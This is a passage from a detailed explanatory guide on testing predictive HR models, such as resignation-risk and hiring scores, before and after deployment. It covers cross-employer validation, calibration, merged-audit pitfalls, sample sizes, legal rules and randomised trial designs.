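Range restriction could also hide an effect, because the researchers compared the risk of contamination with uncorrected coefficients. Suppose a centre's ratings have a true validity of 0.30, and bosses who know the ratings help high scorers enough to raise it to 0.35. If the company promotes mainly high scorers and a study covers only the people promoted, their scores will be less spread out. If the spread among all candidates is 1.2 times the spread among those promoted, the observed correlation falls back to 0.30, the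 same as in an uncontaminated study of all candidates.

The results for career advancement provide a separate check because decision-makers control this outcome most directly. The 33 coefficients varied little more than chance would predict, so their true standard deviation was at most about 0.06. If half were contaminated, half were not, and nothing else differed, the gap between the two halves could be only about 0.11. This check can't rule out contamination that affected nearly all of the coefficients to the same degree.

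One comparison did suggest a self-fulfilling effect. When the criterion was a rating of someone's potential, validity was higher in studies where candidates had received feedback. Gaugler and colleagues note that feedback seems to have inflated these results, but the comparison used only 12 results and was one of 69 correlations of this kind that they tested.

Gaugler and colleagues accept that their null result doesn't address shared preferences. Other findings suggest that these are not the whole explanation either. Centres that used psychologists as assessors had higher validity than those that used managers, even though managers should know better whom their company likes to promote. However, only 10 coefficients came from centres with psychologists alone. Russell and Kuhnert also report a study of shop managers in which assessment ratings correlated at 0.32 with the shop's net profit.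 A boss's preferences can't affect profit directly, although a boss might give favoured managers the better shops.

The null result comes from assessment ratings that were usually one consideration among several, and readers could disagree with them. The risk of contamination depends on how strictly an employer follows the scores, so the result can't show that a predictive HR model's scores are safe to use as a strict cut-off for promotion.

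### Managers who see resignation-risk scores

The evidence on resignation-risk scores themselves is mostly testimony. In 2020 SHRM interviewed several analysts and consultants about the effects of software that flags employees as likely to leave. Helen Poitevin of the research firm Gartner said that a manager "can never un-know that information" and wondered whether it would affect every later decision about the person. Ben Eubanks of Lighthouse Research and Advisory warned that managers might not offer training to flagged staff, even though opportunities to grow are a major reason people stay.

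George LaRocque, an HR technology analyst, was more worried about awkward conversations. In his example, someone moves in with a relative during a difficult period, which adds 30 minutes to their commute. The software may treat the longer commute as a sign that the person will leave. A manager untrained in how to raise the subject could then question the employee awkwardly and cause an avoidable resignation.

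These people have seen many companies use such software, and their concerns fit what the experiments found about labels. But LaRocque's case is hypothetical, and none of them gave a figure for how often managers withhold training or drive somebody out. Their warnings are a good reason to look for harm at a company that uses the scores, but the company can't estimate from them how many extra resignations to expect each year.

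The effect is likely to differ between employees. Recent hires often have a high risk of leaving, and managers know them least. If Raudenbush's finding also holds in workplaces, the scores would have the most influence over many of the people they flag.

Poitevin and LaRocque recommend giving managers risk figures for whole teams instead of the names of individuals. A manager who learns that a department of 60 has an unusually high risk of departures can look at pay or workloads without treating anyone as a likely leaver. However, the company can no longer target offers to the people at risk, which is the main use vendors advertise. In a team of four, the manager will probably guess who is at risk anyway, and may guess wrong.

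## How to test a model before using it at a new employer

An employer can test a model trained at another company before any manager sees its scores, often using outcomes it has already recorded. To test a model that predicts resignations, for example, it can run the model on each employee's record as it stood on 1 January 2025 and compare the scores with who resigned that year. Nobody had the scores in 2025, so they can't have affected who left. If the HR system has since overwritten people's pay or job titles, the test will use information from after that date and make the model look more accurate than it is.

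For a hiring model, the company needs answers that people gave when they applied, and the test still covers only those it hired.

### Which people to hold back

Tests differ in whose records the analyst keeps out of the training data. Alidaee and colleagues used random folds, which hold back a random share of records from the same dataset, so a good result shows only that the model works at the employer that supplied the data.

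Testing on a later period is closer to how employers use models. The analyst fits the model to people hired before a certain date and scores those hired afterwards. If the outcome is leaving within a year, a model fitted on 1 January 2025 should use only people hired before January 2024, because later hires had not had a full year to leave.

Testing a model on a site left out of its training data removes the advantage it gets from site codes or one supervisor's habits. But two warehouses of the same company usually share a pay policy, an appraisal form and a definition of resignation. Only a test at another employer shows whether the model works when these differ.

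Suppose a retailer's model gives these results:

| People tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random fifth of the training period's hires | 0.85 |
| Later hires at the same sites | 0.70 |
| Later hires at a site absent from training | 0.62 |
| Later hires at another employer | 0.60 |

Of the 0.25 drop in AUC, 0.15 appeared when the test moved to later hires, and only 0.02 came from changing employer. If the vendor published only the first and last figures, the whole drop would look like a difference between employers. The retailer should expect an AUC of about 0.70 at its existing sites. For a fair comparison, the analyst should train on the same number of people each time, because holding back whole years or sites leaves less training data.

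### Leaving out one employer at a time

To test a single company's model, an analyst can simply score another employer's staff. A vendor with data from many clients can also find out how well a model trained on several of them works at one it has never seen. With 12 clients, the procedure is as follows:

1. Define the criterion in the same way for all 12, such as resignation within a year, and record dismissals separately.
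2. Set one employer's records aside. Choose the inputs, fill in missing answers and rescale variables using only the other 11.
3. Fit the model to those 11. When choosing its settings by cross-validation, keep everyone from the same employer in the same fold.
4. Fix the cut-off that the vendor would use in practice, then score the people at the employer left out.
5. Compare their scores with their outcomes, and record the results for that employer alone.
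6. Repeat until every employer has been left out once.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Yuan, Kroon and Kramer (2024), in *Building prediction models with grouped data*, advise keeping each group whole because the split should resemble the way the data arose. If one employer's records are spread across folds, cross-validation will favour settings that fit each employer's quirks, and those settings are likely to do badly at the twelfth employer.

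This procedure tests models trained on data from 11 employers, so a good result doesn't show that a model trained on one employer's data would work at another. To find that out, the vendor would have to train a model on each employer's data separately and test it on the others, as Alidaee and colleagues did in Mexico.

### What to report for each employer

AUC shows whether the model still ranks people correctly. To check the probabilities, the analyst fits this equation to the new employer's outcomes:

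log-odds of leaving = a + b × (log-odds predicted by the model)

The calibration intercept is a and the calibration slope is b. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.69, everyone's odds of leaving are twice what the model predicted, so people scored at 10 per cent leave at a rate of about 18 per cent. If the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0.5, the scores are too extreme. People scored at 20 per cent leave at a rate of 33 per cent, and people scored at 80 per cent leave at a rate of 67 per cent. A slope near zero suggests the scores are useless at that employer, and a negative slope suggests higher scorers are less likely to leave.

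The employer also needs the error rates at its cut-off, meaning the share of leavers the model misses and the share of stayers it flags. A cut-off that flags 10 per cent of staff at one employer might flag 40 per cent at another, so a company with 1,000 staff that had planned 100 retention interviews would have a list of 400 people.

Merging the employers into one test can make a useless model look good. Suppose employers A and B have 1,000 staff each, and 10 per cent leave A while 40 per cent leave B. A model scores everyone at A 10 per cent and everyone at B 40 per cent. It can't distinguish between any two colleagues, so its AUC is 0.50 at each employer. Across all 2,000 people the AUC is 0.70, because most leavers worked at B and most stayers work at A. The model is also perfectly calibrated on the merged data.

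### A merged audit of 1,746 positions

The pymetrics data show the same problem with selection rates. The vendor's algorithms classified each applicant for one of 1,746 positions as recommended or not recommended. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the gap is also statistically significant.

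Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. These combined results showed no adverse impact on any racial group. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants at 10.6 per cent of the 772 positions with enough data. Those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. If the algorithms had recommended Black applicants there as often as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. Asian applicants faced adverse impact at 5.3 per cent of positions.

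Bommasani and colleagues give an extreme example of how an audit that merges positions can miss adverse impact in individual positions. An algorithm that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. Merging positions by occupation also hid nearly all of the adverse impact. A merged ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

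Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Without a correction for the number of tests, 17.6 per cent of positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants. In positions with few applicants, a test can miss real adverse impact. If an algorithm recommended 58 per cent of 30 White applicants and 40 per cent of 30 Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.69, but the gap would be far from statistically significant. About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race, so the study probably missed some affected positions.

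New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's guidance describes vendors giving auditors data from several employers, and its worked example seems to combine all the data, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A tool could therefore pass the audit and still have adverse impact at the company that buys it.

Even separate tests can miss that some applicants are rejected everywhere they apply. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. A vendor can look for this problem by scoring one group of applicants with all its models. When Bommasani and colleagues scored 939 applicants with 495 models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. People rejected everywhere they apply might therefore succeed elsewhere if they knew where to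 apply.

Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well anyone did in the job, so they could not test whether Pymetrics's models predicted anything useful, or whether the 42 models used for positions at more than one company worked at each company. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of a client's current employees from random people in its database, using their results in online games.

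### How many leavers a test needs

A test with few leavers says little about a model. If the true AUC is close to 0.5, its standard error is approximately

SE ≈ √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀))

where n₁ is the number of leavers and n₀ the number of stayers. With 100 leavers and 400 stayers, this is √(501/480,000), or 0.032. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 0.06.

| Leavers | Stayers | 95% margin for AUC |
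|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | ±0.134 |
| 50 | 450 | ±0.084 |
| 100 | 400 | ±0.063 |
| 100 | 900 | ±0.060 |
| 400 | 1,600 | ±0.032 |

In a test with 20 leavers, an observed AUC of 0.62 could come from a useless model or from one whose true AUC is 0.75. Adding 500 stayers to a test with 100 leavers hardly helps, because the number of leavers limits precision. A company of 500 people that loses 10 per cent of them a year would need about two years of records to reach 100 leavers.

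The margins are similar for an AUC of 0.70. An employer needs about 80 leavers and 330 stayers to have a four in five chance of showing that a model with a true AUC of 0.60 is better than guessing.

The formula assumes that people leave independently of each other. If 40 of the 100 leavers left because one warehouse closed, the test contains much less information than it would with 100 independent departures. The analyst can allow for this by resampling whole sites instead of individuals when estimating the margin.

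### Predicting the result at the next employer

Suppose a vendor tests its model at several employers, and the AUCs average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A confidence interval shows how precisely the vendor knows the average. An employer that is thinking of buying the model needs a prediction interval, which gives a range for the result of one more test of similar size:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

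Here s is the standard deviation of the results, k is the number of employers tested, and t is a multiplier that accounts for s being an estimate.

| Employers tested | 95% interval for the average AUC | 95% interval for the next employer's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

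After tests at only three employers, the model's performance at the next one could be anywhere from worse than guessing to almost perfect. The range is so wide because three results give only a rough estimate of how much employers differ. An observed standard deviation of 0.05 is consistent with a true one anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.31. Beyond 20 employers, more tests still make the average more precise but do little to narrow the range for the next employer, because the remaining spread comes from differences between employers and noise in each test.

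For comparison, the oil company's biodata key had an average corrected validity of 0.53 across 24 organisations, with a standard deviation of 0.068. The same formula gives a range of roughly 0.39 to 0.67 for the next organisation, so an employer could be fairly confident that the key would be useful there.

These intervals assume that results follow a bell curve, which may be wrong if a model works well at some kinds of employer and fails completely at others. Counting passes and failures avoids that assumption. If a model fails at all three employers tested, it could still work at up to 63 per cent of employers, because at that rate three failures in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time. Likewise, a model that passes at all three could still fail at up to 63 per cent of employers. If 20 employers were tested and all gave the same result, the limit would be 14 per cent.

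Either calculation works only if the next employer resembles those tested. A vendor's test sites are often large clients with good records, so their results may not apply to a firm of 60 people that keeps its HR data in a spreadsheet. Results from leaving out one employer at a time are also not fully independent, because the models share most of their training data. With 12 clients, each model is trained on 11 employers, and any two models have 10 of those in common.

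### What to do after a failed test

If the AUC is good but the intercept or slope is wrong, the employer can recalibrate the model by replacing each predicted log-odds x with a + bx. Alidaee and colleagues used this method, called Platt calibration. At the Mexican firms whose data trained the models, it reduced the average gap between predicted and observed retention from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points, from 8.8 to 5.9, and from 6.3 to 3.8. Recalibration needs less data than building a model because it estimates only a and b, but it cannot help if the AUC is 0.50.

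If the ranking is wrong, the employer can refit the model to its own outcomes. With 100 leavers, it can estimate weights for five inputs much more reliably than for 50, so a short list of inputs that worked elsewhere is a sensible place to start. Smaller employers may not have enough data even for a short list, as Mazo and colleagues found with clients of the Brazilian HR platform.

A third option is to pool many employers' records and include a term for each employer:

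predicted outcome = f(x) + U_g

The function f applies to everyone, and U_g raises or lowers all the predictions for employer g. In a random-effects model, U_g is f's average error at that employer multiplied by n/(n + r). Here n is the number of the employer's people in the data, and r is the variance among colleagues divided by the variance between employers. If r is 9 and the average error is one point, the adjustment is 0.44 points for a firm with 7 people and 0.91 for a firm with 90. A firm with no recorded outcomes gets no adjustment, so its predictions come from f alone.

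Yuan and colleagues tested this approach on 1,454 employees of 199 small and medium-sized firms. The models used 36 inputs from questionnaires for employees and managing directors to predict how strongly employees intended to leave. They compared four types of model, each with five ways of treating the employee's firm, from ignoring it to using random effects. They repeated the test 200 times, holding back about a tenth of the employees each time. In one version, the held-back employees came from firms absent from the training data, and in the other, from firms that were also in the training data.

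In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the best model for new firms averaged many decision trees and used random effects. It explained 32 per cent of the variance in intentions to leave at those firms, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.57. At known firms it explained 28 per cent, about the same as an ordinary regression that ignored which firm people worked for. The study therefore found no sign that the model did worse at new firms, which is good evidence that some patterns hold across many small employers.

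There are several reasons to expect less accuracy when forecasting resignations. People reported their intentions in the same questionnaire that supplied the strongest inputs, including perceived fairness, relations with their manager and career opportunities, so somebody having a bad week might answer all of these questions more negatively. The sample also had only about seven people per firm, too few to measure accuracy at each one. Because the researchers merged people from different firms in each test, some of the 32 per cent could come from distinguishing unhappy firms from happy ones.

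The random effects in this study also changed only each firm's baseline. Yuan and colleagues assumed that every input had the same effect at every firm, so their models could not represent a trait that raises retention at one firm and lowers it at another. A pooled model can use different weights for each employer, but estimating them requires data on many more people from each employer, and a new employer would still get only the average weights.

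Training one model for each group of similar companies is a compromise between a single model for all companies and a separate model for each. Mazo and colleagues say their grouped models worked better than a single model, but they give no figures for the single model. Because they grouped companies mainly by turnover, a new client would need some turnover history before the platform could assign it to a group.

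Grouping companies by promotion rules or local wages might be better than grouping them by turnover at putting together companies where the same inputs predict the same outcome. To test each grouping, the platform could leave out one company at a time and assign it to a group using only the information it would have about a new client. It could then compare how well that group's model and a model trained on all the remaining companies predict outcomes at the company left out.

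An employer with 20 leavers a year can't realistically refit a complicated model or prove that another company's model works. Its best choice is probably a simple pooled model that has passed tests at many similar employers, or no model.

### When employers may borrow validity evidence

The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have applied to American employers since 1978. Under the Guidelines, an employer should show that a selection procedure is valid if it has an adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group. Section 7 allows the employer to rely on somebody else's validity study under three main conditions. The study must clearly show that the procedure is valid, job analyses at both workplaces must show that people perform substantially the same major work behaviours, and the study should normally include evidence of fairness for the relevant groups. The employer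 may not rely on the study if other differences between the workplaces are likely to affect validity significantly.

Job similarity is a sensible condition for a test of performance, but it is a weaker safeguard for a model of retention. Staff at two shops can do identical work while one shop pays more or has a better manager. Section 7's exception for other differences could cover pay and management, but an employer may not know that they matter until it tests the model.

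The Guidelines may soon disappear. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its regulations. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Office of Legal Counsel also rejected the validation requirements as far stricter than Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and proposed presuming that common selection procedures are lawful. Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) object that this conflicts with many years of Supreme Court decisions, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*.

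National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to take final action in November 2026 on rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. Rescission would not repeal Title VII, so workers could still bring claims over procedures that have a disparate impact and are not job-related.

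The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) sets out professional standards in its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). These standards have no legal force, so what happens to the Guidelines doesn't change them. The *Principles* describe three ways to extend evidence to a new workplace: showing that the jobs and settings are similar, combining evidence about the separate components of a job, and using meta-analysis. A meta-analysis of biodata can support using biodata in general, but it is weak support for one company's random forest, which may score the same answers quite differently from the scoring keys in the analysis.

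The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring staff as high-risk. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test such a system must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. A vendor with data only from Mexican shops would struggle to meet that requirement for a model that predicts resignations at German banks. Employers that control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

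Article 15 covers feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could apply to a hiring model that keeps learning from data on the people it selected. It would probably not apply to a fixed resignation model, even if managers stopped offering training to all the employees it flagged.

The high-risk duties in the original EU AI Act begin on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for employment systems, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date applies. The Act does not set a minimum AUC or require testing a model at an employer whose data it was not trained on. A company that wants such a test from a vendor should ask for it in the contract.

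## How to test a model once its scores are in use

Once managers act on resignation-risk scores, the company needs to test separately whether the forecasts are right and whether acting on them helps. For each employee, let Y(0) be 1 if the person would resign within a year if nobody acted on the score, and 0 if not. Let Y(1) be the same outcome if the company made that person a retention offer. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. A forecast of 20 per cent is right if Y(0) averages 0.20 among people with that score. The benefit of the offer is the average of Y(0) − Y(1), which is how much it lowers the resignation rate.

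Tracking AUC after launch doesn't show whether the model's forecasts were right or whether acting on them worked. In the 1,000-employee example, suppose managers make offers to 120 of the 200 flagged staff, and 28 of the 200 resign, along with 80 of the other 800. The AUC is 0.53, but there are two possible explanations. Perhaps the flagged staff's risk of resigning without an offer was 20 per cent, as the model predicted, and the offers halved it for those who received them, which kept 12 people. Or perhaps the risk was only 14 per cent and the offers did nothing, so the forecast was too high and the company wasted its money.

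Wisconsin's education department scores pupils in grades 5 to 8 on their chance of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that the scores had an AUC of 0.80 in use, compared with the 0.86 estimated in earlier work. The scores also understated pupils' chances of graduating. Help that worked would lower the AUC and make the scores too pessimistic, but an ordinary change in the schools could do the same, so these results alone can't show whether the help worked.

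Changing a model's inputs doesn't measure the benefit of acting either. Ribes, Touahri and Perthame simulated five retention programmes by editing employees' records and rerunning their turnover model. When they recorded every manager as having been in post for less than two years, the predicted share of leavers fell from 41.5 to 32.3 per cent. But no managers had actually moved, and teams with long-serving managers may differ from other teams in many ways that rotating the managers wouldn't change.

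### Recording scores that nobody sees

In a silent period, the company runs the model on live data and stores the scores where no manager can see them. A year later, it compares the scores with who resigned. This measures how accurately the model predicts resignations when no one acts on its scores. Unlike a test on old records, it also uses data as the HR system delivers them, with late entries and gaps.

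"No action" here means that nobody acts on the score. Managers still give raises and withhold promotions for their usual reasons, so the result may stop applying if they change how they make these decisions. The company also has to keep the scores secret. If an HR analyst mentions a few names to managers, those people's outcomes can't be counted as no-action outcomes.

The drawback is a year's delay. If the retention offer in the example works, the company loses 20 people it could have kept. At the end of the year, the company still knows nothing about Y(1).

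A company can keep a silent group after launch by hiding the scores of a random tenth of its teams. With 10,000 staff, the group would have about 1,000 people and perhaps 120 leavers, enough to estimate the AUC to within about 0.06. With 1,000 staff, it would have about 12 leavers, too few to be useful.

### Showing the scores to managers chosen at random

A company can measure how the scores affect careers by scoring every employee but showing the results only to randomly chosen managers. It then compares flagged employees whose managers saw the scores with flagged employees whose managers did not. The difference reflects the combined effect of everything managers do with a score, from arranging a raise to withdrawing training. The employees whose managers did not see the scores also provide new data on what happens when nobody acts on the predictions.

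Randomising who can use the scores is the most direct test of whether to use them at all, but a null result is hard to interpret. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot study that randomised which caseworkers could use a tool recommending programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Such a trial shows that giving caseworkers the tool achieved little, but not what would have happened if they had followed its advice.

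Trials of early-warning systems in American schools had similar problems. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils that randomly assigned around half the schools to introduce a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the other schools, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. They had also struggled to put the system into practice.

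An employer should record which managers open the score dashboard. It should still compare all employees under one randomly chosen group of managers with all employees under the other, whether or not their managers looked at the scores, because managers who look may be better managers anyway.

### Making offers by lot

Randomising who gets the retention offer isolates the offer's effect, Y(0) − Y(1). HR should make the offers without telling managers whom the model flagged. Otherwise the trial measures the combined effect of the label and the offer.

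The company needs to include some unflagged staff in the test to find out whether the scores improve its choices. Suppose a fifth of staff are flagged, and the offer cuts resignations from 20 to 10 per cent among them and from 10 to 7 per cent among the rest. Every 100 offers would then prevent 10 resignations if they went to flagged staff, compared with 4.4 if they went to staff picked at random. If the offer prevented as many resignations among unflagged staff as among flagged staff, it would still be worth making, but the scores would not help the company choose who should get it.

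In the largest recent experiment of this kind in hiring, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. According to Zhao and Wei, 67,056 of them were eligible, and the company randomly assigned each to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or the AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

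In the AI group, 9.73 per cent of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70 per cent in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to be employed there for at least a month. Most of the company's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be worse.

Most of the gain in retention came from the extra offers, since the number of people retained per offer rose by only about 4 per cent. But that number would probably have fallen if the AI interviews had merely led recruiters to lower their standards. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

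The comparison counts everyone assigned to the AI, including the 5 per cent who ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to one. Dropping them would have left a more willing group to compare with all the human-interviewed applicants. The experiment tested a way of collecting information and not a predictive score, but an employer could test a score in the same way by choosing at random which applicants' scores recruiters see. PSG now uses random assignment when it introduces its own AI tools, Jabarian said in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*

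### Introducing a model site by site

Companies often launch software at a few sites at a time, so the sites still without it can serve as a comparison group. Suppose average job tenure rises from 100 to 130 days at a site that introduces a hiring test, and from 100 to 105 days at a site that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect is 25 days. This is right only if tenure would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both sites. If headquarters starts with the sites that have the worst turnover, turnover there may fall even without the test, so it is better to choose the order at random.

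Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used a staggered introduction that nobody had randomised. Fifteen firms with routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work, had bought a questionnaire that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The data covered nearly 266,000 hires, about two-thirds of them from before testing began. Turnover was very high, with a median of 99 days among jobs that had ended. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

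log(tenure) = α × testing + site effect + month-of-hire effect

where "testing" is 1 if the site had adopted the test when it hired the person. The site effect removes lasting differences between sites, and the month effect removes changes common to all of them. With further controls for each firm's yearly changes, local unemployment and each site's own trend, α was 0.23, so people hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer. The chance of lasting six months rose by 6 percentage points, and of lasting a year by 7.5.

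Hoffman and colleagues point out that the firms had chosen to buy the test, so other firms might gain less from it. The firms may also have changed other things when they began testing. The vendor knew of no such changes but might not have heard about them.

The test may have lengthened jobs by less than the researchers estimated. Among hires whose jobs had ended, greens had stayed about 11 per cent longer than yellows, and yellows about 20 per cent longer than reds. If those gaps held for all applicants, a firm that switched from hiring at random to hiring only greens would lengthen jobs by about 9 per cent, compared with the estimated 14 per cent for completed jobs. The gaps among all applicants may be larger, because managers hired reds only when they seemed unusually promising, or something besides the test may have improved retention.

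Managers were free to overrule the test, and hires left sooner under managers who overruled it more often. This is weaker evidence that firms should follow the scores strictly, because the data didn't include job offers. A manager whose top-scoring (green) applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had passed them over.

### Comparing people near a cut-off

A company that acts only on scores above a fixed cut-off can compare the people just above it with those just below. The two groups have nearly the same records, but the company acts only on the first. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

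Wisconsin labels a pupil high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of error of about 0.03 for nearly everyone, is below 0.785. A pupil with a score of 0.754 gets the label, while one with 0.756 is labelled moderate-risk. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). They estimated that being labelled moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all.

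The estimates are imprecise because few pupils were close to a cut-off. The system had scored about 215,000 pupils whose outcomes were known, but the high-risk estimate came from 1,888 of them. That estimate applies only to pupils near that cut-off, so it doesn't show whether the label helps somebody with a predicted chance of 30 per cent. It also doesn't separate the effects of tutoring, counselling and anything else that schools did in response.

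Comparing people on either side of a hiring cut-off is also difficult because the employer never sees how those below it would have done in the job. It can solve this by hiring some of them by lottery. Suppose it has 100 vacancies, hires the top 80 applicants outright, and draws the other 20 at random from the next 60, whose predicted chances of staying fall evenly from 52 to 46 per cent. The best 20 of those 60 would average 51 per cent and a random 20 would average 49, so the employer can expect to retain 0.4 fewer workers with the lottery. It therefore loses little by testing applicants just below the cut-off, but it learns nothing about those far below it.

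### How many people a trial needs

Let p₀ be the share who leave without the offer and p₁ the share who leave with it. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80 per cent power, which means a four in five chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For a fall from 20 to 15 per cent, n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 900.

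| Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 20% | 18% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |

If a model flags one employee in five, a company needs about 9,000 staff to have 1,800 flagged people. The 1,000-employee company has 200, or 100 in each arm. It would have an even chance of detecting an offer that halved resignations, and about a 15 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the resignation rate from 20 to 15 per cent.

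Assigning whole teams requires more people than assigning individuals, because teammates share a manager and often leave for the same reasons. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trial members in each team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' outcomes. With 10 flagged people per team and a ρ of 0.05, the 900 becomes about 1,300. If whole sites are assigned instead, with 50 flagged people at each and the same ρ, it becomes about 3,100.

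Trials of disclosure are also difficult because many managers may do nothing. If only one in ten responds to a score, and those who do halve the risk, resignations among flagged staff fall from 20 to 19 per cent. Detecting that fall takes nearly 25,000 people in each arm, even before allowing for the grouping of staff into teams. Hiring trials also need large samples to detect small effects. By the same formula, a trial would need about 12,400 applicants in each arm to detect the rise in offers from 8.70 to 9.73 per cent that Jabarian and Henkel found.

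### Options for a small employer

A small employer can run a trial jointly with others. If a vendor persuades 30 clients with 60 flagged staff each to run the same trial, randomising within each client, the combined trial has the 1,800 people it needs. The result is an average across the 30 clients, but that is much better than 30 separate trials that each produce no significant result.

A single employer can study managers' behaviour rather than resignations. Suppose managers who don't see the scores give training to 60 per cent of flagged staff, and managers who do see them give it to 40 per cent. About 95 flagged people in each group would be enough to detect that difference, or somewhat more if the company assigns whole teams. The 1,000-employee company could probably discover that its managers were withdrawing training, though it could never prove that this made people resign. I think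 the withdrawal alone would be reason enough to stop showing managers the scores.

An employer can also ask whether it needs individual scores. In Wisconsin, five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing pupils by the characteristics of their schools and districts would target help as effectively as individual scores do. They assume that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, and they warn against applying the result to places with different social patterns. But if most of a company's resignations come from two warehouses, it would do better to start with the manager of each warehouse than with a list of names.

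Some interventions don't need a trial. A yearly conversation about each person's career takes little time and is unlikely to do harm, so a company of 60 people can offer one to everyone.

### High risk and high benefit

Retention programmes usually start with the people at highest risk. But somebody who has already signed a contract elsewhere has a risk near 100 per cent, and a raise probably won't change that. A risk model estimates the average of Y(0) for people with record x. Choosing whom to help requires a model of the treatment effect, which for resignations is

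τ(x) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x]

The two can rank people very differently. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses trials in which New York community colleges sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In the 2017 trial, which included 25,167 students, the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37 to 43 per cent. The paper then uses the trial data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half the students.

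Reminding the half least likely to apply would have achieved less than a third of the full gain, which is worse than choosing half at random. Reminding the half most likely to apply would have done well. The best rule, which gave priority to students with middling chances of applying, achieved about 75 per cent of the gain. A text message seems to have helped students who were nearly ready to apply but done little for those who were far from ready.

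That rule came from a simple model in which a reminder changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount. The same assumption leads to a different rule for most workforces. If a raise halved everyone's odds of leaving, a 5 per cent risk would fall by 2.4 percentage points, a 20 per cent risk by 9, a 50 per cent risk by 17 and a 95 per cent risk by only 4.5. The students' average chance of missing the deadline was 63 per cent, so those at highest risk were well above 50 per cent. If nearly all of a company's employees have risks below 50 per cent, a raise would reduce the risk most for those at highest risk.

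Whether raises work like that has to be tested, and some evidence from customers suggests they may not. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza, which found that a customer-retention programme did considerably worse when customers were chosen by their predicted risk of leaving than when they were chosen by the programme's estimated effect on them. The best action may also vary between employees. One might stay for more money and another for a different shift, and a single risk score can't distinguish them.

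Treatment-effect models need data from a large trial. Even in the trial of 25,167 students, the most flexible estimates were noisy, and the simple model was better for selecting whom to treat. An employer with a trial of 2,000 people should probably estimate the effect for three or four risk bands rather than for each person.

### Keeping records for retraining

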